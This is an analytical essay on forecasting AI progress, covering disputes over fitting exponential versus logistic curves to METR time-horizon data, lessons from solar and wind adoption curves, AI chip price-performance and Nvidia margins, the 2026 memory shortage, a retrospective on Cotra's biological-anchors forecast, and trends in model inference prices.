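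That paper is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), a preprint that Hammond counted as debunked in real time, though it is more careful than its reputation suggests. METR had reported that a logistic curve fitted to its data would have an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

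Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect the trend to level off. They treat a model's capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning built on top of it, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially, because one component takes off as another flattens, and that it levels off once the last component has passed its inflection point. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another advance as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the field.

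Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aimed to show how fragile existing forecasts are. They gave the later conference version, *Position*, a firmer title, which denies that AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, but they still say they are not making a rigorous forecast.

The simple logistic fit was weak from the start because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. In their fit, a 20% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 20% miss on a four-minute one, so a few recent models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues concede that their comparison with METR's exponential is unfair, both for this reason and because they judged every curve on the data used to fit it.

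Results from later AI models ruled out the simple curve. With an inflection point in June 2025, the curve would level off at about twice the value it had reached by then. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5, released that August, at around two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling would have been below five hours. METR's February 2026 estimate of 14 hours is well above that, even when halved to allow for measurement error. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, reaches a similar conclusion but warns that the newest points are especially noisy.

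The two-part curve has not had the same test. Its forecasts matched METR's exponential until July 2026, so models released in the spring cannot be used to choose between them. METR added its last model in May, a few weeks before the forecasts diverged, with a notice that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AI models have kept improving since then, but this series can no longer show whether they are still on the exponential trend.

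### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR's result puts the inflection point far in the future, while Ge and colleagues' result puts it in the past, which illustrates this sensitivity.

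The algebra shows how bad the problem is. Well before the inflection point, the logistic is approximately

S(t) ≈ (L × e^(−kt₀)) × e^(kt)

The ceiling L and the date t₀ appear only in the combined term in brackets, so early data can fix that term but not L or t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged. For a series that doubles every seven months, a ceiling about 1,000 times higher, with an inflection point almost six years later, would fit the early data equally well.

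This also weakens METR's other reason. A logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. With a seven-month doubling time, the curve is only 20% below the exponential 14 months before its inflection point. At the inflection point it is lower by a factor of two, which is about the error that Kwa gives for a single estimate of the time horizon. The absence of visible slowing is therefore good evidence that the inflection point is not well in the past, but poor evidence about the next year or two.

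A curve's shape also depends on its scale, so a straight line in the logarithm of minutes does not necessarily mean that ability grew steadily. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026 and did not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

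### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander offers an estimate for people who think they know nothing about what drives the trend. He uses Lindy's law, under which a process of unknown nature should last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend should continue for another seven years. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next s years is s/(s + T), which gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that this one ends within the next two years.

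This estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. If the present, faster trend began with the first reasoning models, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote, and Lindy's law would put the chance of a change within two years at 54%. Lindy's law provides no way to determine which starting date is right.

His three examples also don't show how often people call the end of a trend too early, because he picked cases where the forecasters were wrong. Limits on growth have sometimes been about right. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, an Oxford thesis by Baumgärtner (2025), reviews several studies that used the history of older technologies to cap the growth of renewables. One set the cap at 26% a year in the early phase, another at 20% and a third at 15%. Solar grew faster than all of these caps, but Baumgärtner judges them reasonable or adequate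 for wind, so a forecaster who ignored such limits because of solar would have been wrong about wind.

Alexander puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI will never reach some alarming level. He says they should either model what drives progress, including the growth of data centres and of algorithms, or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law. That is reasonable, but by his own figures there is a 50% chance that the trend changes within seven years, so anyone who extrapolates further than that also needs a model, for instance of how long spending and energy supply can keep up.

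The forum post on tenfold growth is an example of a reasoned forecast of slowing. It predicts that the pace will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than they do. That forecast may be wrong, but it gives a cause and a date that people can check.

### What adoption curves reveal about inflection points

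Researchers at Oxford have studied the same statistical problem in the spread of technologies such as solar power, electric cars and mobile phones. Adoption has a more obvious ceiling than AI capability, since a country can only use so much electricity, but in both cases the ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 noisy logistic curves with known ceilings and fitted each one using only its early data. When the data covered the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and the estimated inflection point was seven years away when the true one was ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, but the estimated growth rate was nearly right at every stage.

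These results support extrapolating over short horizons, because the growth rate is the part of the curve that early data reveal. But a forecaster who fits an S-curve to early data will tend to predict that growth ends too soon, even if the series really is an S-curve. According to *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of passenger road transport, even the timescale of a logistic curve can't be determined without data from beyond the inflection point.

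The estimated ceiling also depends on how the curve is fitted. Wagenvoort's main method uses data transformed so that the noise is the same size throughout. When he instead minimised squared errors in the raw values, as Ge and colleagues did for their simple curve, the middle half of his ceiling estimates ranged from a fifth of the true value to 20 times it. He developed a correction for the bias, but it works poorly when the data are few and noisy. He doubts that it is valid even for electric cars, for which he had 15 yearly observations, and most AI series are shorter.

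Real data behave like the simulations. Baumgärtner took a published method for finding the year of fastest growth in each country's wind and solar power and applied it to data ending in successive past years. With data up to 2005, the method put the peak of German wind growth in 2004. With data up to 2018, it put the peak in about 2016, and with one more year of data, it put the peak in the future. On average, each extra year of data moved the estimated peak 0.6 years later for wind and 0.3 years later for solar. Other researchers fitted logistic curves to data up to 2015 and concluded that the world's wind and solar capacity would level off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030, but it had reached 2.4 terawatts by 2023.

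Baumgärtner finds no reliable sign of when solar and wind will stop growing exponentially, but he does not conclude that the growth will continue. He writes that "some questions cannot be answered" with short and noisy data. He also warns against adding parameters to make a model more realistic. An exponential will eventually be wrong because it has no ceiling. A logistic curve adds one, but if the ceiling can't be estimated from the data, the extra parameter can add more error than it removes.

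Wagenvoort's solar forecasts are very uncertain, even though he had far better evidence than AI forecasters have. He combined decades of solar data with 120 historical growth curves to learn what shapes such curves usually take. His median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 13,000 to 470,000, a 36-fold spread.

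## The cost of computing

If extrapolation carries over from energy to any part of AI, it should carry over to chips, the closest counterpart to solar panels.

Epoch AI works out price-performance for each quarter by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them:

price-performance = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip. Performance is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by bits prevents a chip from looking twice as good just because it works with numbers half as long. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and about 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The exponential that best fits the twelve quarters grows 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

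A longer comparison, over nine years, gives the same rate of improvement, about 49% a year. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did at launch in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it provides about 37 times as much computing power per dollar. This compares only two chips from one company, but the match suggests that the recent pace is not just a product of the AI boom.

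### A trend made of steps

Epoch AI gives most chips a single price for as long as they are on sale, so its price-performance series rises mainly when buyers switch to a better chip. Until the middle of 2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 line, and price-performance grew only 6% a year. Then Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, and price-performance roughly doubled every year. The table shows this switch using averages calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

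| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 |

Extrapolating 6% a year from the middle of 2024 would have given about 1.06 by the end of 2025, less than half the actual figure. Extrapolating the annual doubling now would give eightfold growth over three years, compared with 3.3-fold at 49% a year. The estimated growth rate also depends on the method. For the same twelve quarters, Farmer and Lafond's estimate of drift, which uses only the first and last values, gives about 40% a year.

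The steps also make the fitted line look more certain than it is. The line is too high for five quarters in a row, from late 2023 to late 2024, and then too low throughout 2025. Because the errors come in runs, the twelve quarters contain much less information than twelve independent observations would. They also include only one large step, so the true uncertainty range is probably wider than 36% to 66%.

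The latest step up in price-performance was nearly over by the last quarter of 2025, when the increase was only about 2.5%. The next rise depends on how soon buyers move to Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, whose first large systems had shipped by November 2026. For the next year or two, Nvidia's release schedule is therefore better evidence of where price-performance is heading than the long-run trend line.

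### Prices and costs

Wright's law is about what a product costs to make, whereas Epoch AI's series mostly uses what buyers pay. The difference is very large in this market. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, so 56 cents of every dollar was profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Price and cost are related by

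price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

so Nvidia charged about $4 for every dollar of direct cost. If competition cut the margin to 50%, it would charge $2. Customers would get twice as much computing for their money without any improvement in the chips or the factories, which is as much as the 49% trend delivers in 1.7 years.

Even a high margin does not distort the trend if it stays constant. Nvidia's was 73.4% a year earlier, and the change since then raised its prices relative to its costs by only about 6%. But if the margin shrinks, prices will fall faster than costs for a while, and anyone who fits a trend to those years will overestimate how fast prices fall afterwards.

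Epoch AI's average also mixes two kinds of price. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, because they have mostly used the chips themselves or rented them out. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e appears to deliver 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise the average even if no chip got better.

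The chips' production cost is harder to find out. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates it for one Blackwell chip that sells for $30,000–40,000. The two pieces of silicon that do the calculating cost about $900. Packaging, which joins them to the memory, costs $1,100, and packages that fail add about $1,000 more. The gap between cost and price implies a margin of around 80%. That figure leaves out research and development, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's actual margin to be lower because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems.

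Moore's original observation was about the calculating silicon, which accounts for only $900, or a seventh, of the cost of making a B200. Memory is the largest expense, but Epoch AI's series doesn't count it towards performance, even though the calculating units would sit idle without fast memory to supply them with data.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs across the main AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share rose largely because designers put more memory on each chip. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200. The trend therefore only partly resembles a wind farm whose turbines get cheaper while everything else costs the same. Two years of data are also too few to show whether the cost of a gigabyte has permanently stopped falling.

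### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory became much more expensive in 2026. A basic memory chip for laptops cost $27.50 in October, more than double the price a year earlier and the nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026). Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's memory of this kind, have been moving supply towards AI.

The shortage has reached AI hardware too. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that assemblers warned large customers in August that servers with Nvidia chips will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027. Amazon's cloud business had already raised its prices for such chips by 20%. Nvidia has a gross margin of about 75% and could have absorbed the increase, but it is passing it on. Hively (2026) still found the outlook gloomy in November, in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

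Rents have risen faster than purchase prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. List prices were still rising in the autumn. Amazon's rate for reserved H100s went from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October, according to IntuitionLabs. An ageing chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so these increases come from demand exceeding supply.

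The 49% figure reflects none of this, because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, uses one purchase price for most chips and leaves out the rest of the server. A 2027 computing budget based on extending that trend will therefore assume prices that are too low.

Solar went through something similar in 2021, when polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells, ran short. Its price fell to a record low of $6.80 per kilogram in June 2020, then rose by more than 338% in 16 months, according to Canary Media's *What's behind solar's polysilicon shortage* (2021). Solar module prices rose only 14% between January and September 2021, from $0.21 to $0.24 per watt, because the companies that turn polysilicon into modules absorbed much of the increase. Prices in long-term contracts for solar electricity rose by nearly 10%, S&P Global (2021) reported.

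Modules had been getting about 11% cheaper each year, so a 14% price rise undid a little over a year of progress. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, a 15% rise in server prices undoes only about four months of progress.

The solar shortage passed, and by May 2025 PV Tech was reporting falling prices for both polysilicon and the wafers cut from it. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a price rise lifts the forecast for every later year, but a forecaster who knows a shortage caused the rise can expect part of it to reverse once new factories open. One solar episode can't show how long that reversal will take for memory, where demand from AI is still growing quickly. AI computing also has a dominant seller that has chosen to protect its margin.

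### Whether AI chips follow Wright's law

Epoch AI's 49% is a rate per year, so it estimates the general form of Moore's law and does not test Wright's law. Its sales figures do allow a rough calculation of the learning rate. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the total computing power of all chips sold since January 2023 doubled about four times, while the price of a unit of computing power fell by about 60%. That implies a learning rate of 21%, similar to solar's.

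The agreement means very little. The same calculation gives a learning rate of 7% up to the middle of 2024 and 27% after that, because it picks up only the switch to Blackwell. It also ignores chips sold before 2023. Including them would reduce the number of doublings and raise the learning rate.

A proper test would need manufacturing costs for a constant unit of performance over many doublings of production, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers only 2024 and 2025. Researchers would also have to decide whose experience counts, since memory makers learned most of what they know from making memory for computers and phones. The growth rate of production would have to change markedly at some point, because Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially at a steady rate.

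Investors who publish experience-curve forecasts for AI hardware often hold shares that gain value if people believe the forecasts. Outsiders can't check the claimed learning rates without the cost and production figures.

### A forecast built on the cost of computing

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used trends in computing to predict when AI would match human abilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

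Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Her estimates, or "biological anchors", came from comparisons with nature, such as the computing power of a human brain or the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average and asked when developers would have that much. The answer depended on effective compute, the computation in a training run adjusted for how well the methods use it:

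growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar × algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the reduction in computation needed for a given result due to better methods rather than better chips. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later estimates for 2020–2025, which John Crox had collected to check a successor to her model. Cotra was close on spending and price-performance. Her main error was assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the later estimate is 200%. She also left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

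A simplified version of the model shows how one component can move the date so far. Suppose that effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020, which is roughly the distance in Cotra's report, and that it grows at a constant rate. Then

years needed = 12 / log₁₀(growth factor per year)

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's values | 3.6× | 21.6 | 2042 |
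| Physical computation corrected | 4.7× | 17.9 | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 11.7 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date by almost nine years. The full models are more complicated but behave the same way. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the successor model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also had to lower the model's estimate of the computation needed for full automation, reasoning that AI could already do a small share of AI research.

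Cotra arrived at 30% by adjusting a measured trend downwards. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown of image-recognition models. The computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test in a way they could not for human-level AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on any other. Extrapolating the study's trend would have moved the date in the simplified model from 2042 to 2038. Her judgement therefore made the forecast worse, but the trend alone would still have been much too slow. Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and recognising images as well as a 2012 model was an easy task.

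Cotra's range was too narrow as well. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values rather than distributions for quantities such as algorithmic progress.

This retrospective checks the components against measurements, but it can only compare the final date with current expectations, which could also be wrong. No one has tested the anchors either. Astral Codex Ten argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That makes the average stable, but the middle estimate could still be wrong.

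Reasoning models are another difficulty. They improve by computing for longer when they answer, but Cotra's model counted only the computation used in training. Astral Codex Ten calls the effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Some critics think it explains much of the recent speed-up. If they are right, Cotra's model omitted a change in how AI progresses, as well as getting a number wrong.

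One participant in the comments on Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single wrong number was to blame. If social pressure had already led Cotra to a respectable-sounding date, she might have adjusted some other component to keep it, without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone replied that she had little room to adjust the model, because there was essentially one usable study of algorithmic progress and her other values were about right. The participant answered that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes to the model, none of them simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she had more room than the reply suggested, but not that she used it to reach a date she had already chosen.

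## The price of using a model

A watt of solar capacity does the same job whoever made the panel, so buyers can compare a panel from 1976 with one from 2019. AI has no equivalent unit, because tokens differ in quality from model to model and two models may use very different numbers of them to complete the same task. Users want finished work, which nobody sells in standard units. Even the market price of a token is hard to determine. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, notes that no token price captures all activity.

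### Four prices

Writers who describe AI as getting cheaper or more expensive usually have one of four prices in mind.

The price per token is what a company charges for using a model, quoted per million tokens. Most companies charge less for input, the text a user sends, than for output, the text the model writes, so analysts often average the two prices, giving input three times the weight of output.

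The fixed-capability price depends on both token prices and the number of tokens that models use. For a score of s:

fixed-capability price = minimum of (tokens used × price per token), over all models scoring at least s

The frontier price is the cost of running the model that currently has the best score, again calculated as the number of tokens times the price per token.

The price per finished task also takes account of failure, and is most useful as a share of what a person would charge for the same work:

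price per finished task = price per attempt / probability of success

This formula assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt for free and try again. If someone has to check each attempt, their time adds to the price.

The example below uses invented numbers for a task that a person would do for $60. The old model was the best available last year, and the other two came out this year.

| | Old best model | New small model | New best model |
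|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Price per attempt | $1.00 | $0.20 | $16.00 |
| Probability of success | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Price per finished task | $2.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Share of the human price | 3.3% | 0.7% | 33% |

In one year, the best model's price per token fell by 20%, the price of a fixed level of capability fell fivefold, and the frontier price rose 16-fold. The price per finished task fell fivefold for users who switched to the small model, but rose tenfold for users who wanted the highest success rate.

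*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Jean-Stanislas Denain, Epoch AI, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The total cost fell roughly threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so the cost per token roughly tripled. A forecaster who tracked only token prices would have wrongly concluded that this level of mathematical ability was getting more expensive.

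### The price per token

OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and estimates of how far prices have fallen since then depend on which newer model it is compared with. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares it with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, which implies that prices fell about fourfold a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model of July 2026, which costs $1. That is a 60-fold fall, or about twofold a year. Both calculations are correct, and both newer models are far better than GPT-3.

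Du fits a separate exponential to each of three price tiers. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and their prices halved every 1.1 years. Prices halved every 1.55 years in the middle tier and about every 3.6 years for flagship models, which cost more than $5. All three fits are weak. The date explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices, and 19% and 31% in the other two tiers.

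The tiers are a bigger problem, because Du defines them by price. A flagship that drops from $6 to $4 leaves its tier and no longer counts towards the tier's decline, which tends to make flagship prices look stable. Du also applies the definitions inconsistently. One passage treats GPT-4, which cost $30, as a flagship, while another uses it as the start of the middle tier's decline. The middle tier's curve begins at about $61, although Du caps that tier at $5.

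Du's other main finding is a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4o at $5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Du takes the break as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. The statistical evidence for the break is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.005 implies, because Du tested every possible date and kept the one with the strongest break, and that p-value is valid only for a date chosen in advance. Under the usual test for a searched date, the result just misses significance at the 5% level. The price war itself did happen. If it caused much of the decline, the trend has a limit that technical progress would not have, because sellers have only so much margin to give up.

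Flagship prices since then have moved in different directions at different companies, so there is no single trend to extrapolate. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) describes Google's prices as tripling each year and OpenAI's flagship as getting cheaper and then more expensive again, while Anthropic lowered the price of its most powerful models. Tunguz, an investor, attributes the changes to strategy, with companies cutting prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raising them when cash is tight.

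The effective price, which is what buyers actually pay per token, also differs from the list price. According to YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026), customers can cut the cost of input tokens by about 90% by reusing prompts that the provider has already processed, and they can also switch to a cheaper model. In YipitData's combined sample of large enterprises and smaller developers, the effective price fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% between January and May 2026. Over those months, enterprises were moving more of their work to expensive models, while developers were looking for lower prices.

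The decline then sped up again. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that firms paid 41% less per token in September than in March. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price per token on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, fell 83% between early January and mid-November. These series cover different buyers, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a forecaster extending YipitData's trend in June would have expected prices to fall by 14% a year based on the latest five months of data, or 63% a year based on the six months before that.

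The average price per token, weighted by use, can fall sharply without any model getting cheaper. Suppose half of all tokens come from a model that costs $10 per million and half from one that costs $0.50, for an average of $5.25 per million. If users shift work to the cheaper model until it supplies 90% of tokens, the average drops 72%, to $1.45. This seems to have happened in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) puts the weighted average price 39% below October's. But overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) found that 83% of the 374 paid models on OpenRouter kept the same list price all month, and that the rest had almost as many price rises as cuts.

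Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that token prices and AI chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Tokens can get cheaper while computing gets more expensive if users switch to models that need less of it, or if sellers accept thinner margins. You can't tell from a token price which of these is happening, although only the first could continue for long.

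### The price of a fixed score

Comparing prices at a fixed score removes much of this confusion. In 2024, the venture capital firm a16z did this with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that the price of using a model that reached a particular score had fallen by a factor of 1,000 in three years. It proposed a rule of thumb, still in use, that this price falls tenfold every year.

Epoch AI published a more systematic study in March 2025. It chose a series of target scores on each of six benchmarks, such as the score GPT-4 got. For each target, it listed the models that were the cheapest to reach that score when they were released, then fitted an exponential to their prices per token. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year depending on the target, with a median of 50. Matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, got 40 times cheaper each year. The median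 rose to 200 when Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, but Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls might not last.

The well-known upper estimate, a 900-fold price decline per year, is based on only four models released over seven months. They make up the steepest series in Epoch AI's published prices. This series tracks the lowest price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a factor of about 62. The 900-fold figure comes from extrapolating the fitted line to a full year. At the low end of the range, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU fell from $2.00 to $0.07 over 19 months, or about ninefold a year.

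The 21 series also overlap, because one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, is the last and cheapest point in nine of them. Small models can do unusually well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers sometimes train on test questions by accident or tailor their training to a benchmark. If Phi 4's scores overstated its general ability, all nine estimated rates would be too high.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they generate so many more tokens that comparing token prices would be misleading. That was sensible in early 2025, but it excluded the kind of model that has led the field since.

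Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records, by the model's token price. The token prices came from Internet Archive snapshots, dated April 2024 to November 2025, of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The other two benchmarks are a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs and for which they had only 21 prices.

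They then estimated this equation for each benchmark:

log(benchmark price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

where t is the date in years, ε is the error and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The score has to be in the equation because newer models tend to be both better and more expensive to run, and without it those two effects would hide the fall in price. The logit stretches the scale near the top. Going from 85% to 95% counts as three times the improvement of going from 50% to 60%. The yearly fall in price at a constant score is then e^(−β₂).

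For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Open-weight models are models anyone can download and run.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models not beaten on both price and score | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (0.7–32) |
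| Open-weight models among them | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | too few |
| The same, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) | too few |
| All models in the dataset | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first row as a five- to tenfold fall in price each year. The interval for software bugs is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all.

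The second and third rows separate technical progress from other causes. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight models alone, which suggests that sellers of closed models were cutting their margins. By this measure, competition contributed a factor of about 1.2 a year on the science questions and 2.5 on mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues then divide by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about three a year for algorithmic progress. Dividing instead by 1.49, the recent improvement in chip price-performance, gives almost the same result.

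The choice of sample matters much more. Among all open-weight models, including those that earlier ones had beaten on price and score, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval that includes no change. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were prioritizing other things, such as speed. The faster figure, a factor of three, is the right one for a buyer who always switches to the best deal, but it doesn't measure how quickly the typical developer is making models more efficient.

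The equation also assumes that prices fall equally fast at every score, but when Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Over two years, those rates would cut the first price about 960-fold and the second about threefold. They think that distillation, the training of small models on the outputs of large ones, may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that abilities are expensive when they first appear and get cheaper fastest soon afterwards. If so, the price of reaching today's hardest score will fall more slowly as time passes, and its early rate of decline will be a poor guide to its later price.

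### Why the two estimates differ

A factor of five to ten a year is far below Epoch AI's median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations: they count all the tokens a model uses, study a later period, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The token count can explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI checked its price trends against the cost of whole evaluations, and the largest difference it found was a 200-fold annual fall instead of a 400-fold one. But the check included no reasoning models, so the effect could be larger in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

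Timing might explain the gap, because prices may fall unusually fast in a technology's first years, which Gundlach and colleagues' data miss. Epoch AI's results are evidence against this, since they show the fastest falls from 2024 onwards. Timing could still explain the gap if progress slowed during 2025, after Epoch AI's data end. Du's index of quality per dollar is consistent with such a slowdown, as it rises fourfold during 2024 and hardly at all over the following year, but it relies on rough composite scores for quality.

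The number of models probably matters, because a line through four prices over seven months can be extremely steep by chance, and Epoch AI's method produces many such lines. Denain, who also works at Epoch AI, now puts the fall at very roughly five to ten times a year and calls the organisation's earlier study less than ideal evidence. The two groups therefore roughly agree on the lower figure, though his estimate is too loose to independently confirm the rate with any precision.

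### The price of the best score

While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the price of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can happen. If inference (running a trained model) gets ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

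Some of the progress on benchmarks came from spending more per question. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer among the most cost-efficient models rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about twofold a year with the cost of the run held constant. Spending made less difference on the other two benchmarks. On the mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier, whereas on GPQA Diamond the scores available within a fixed budget had levelled off.

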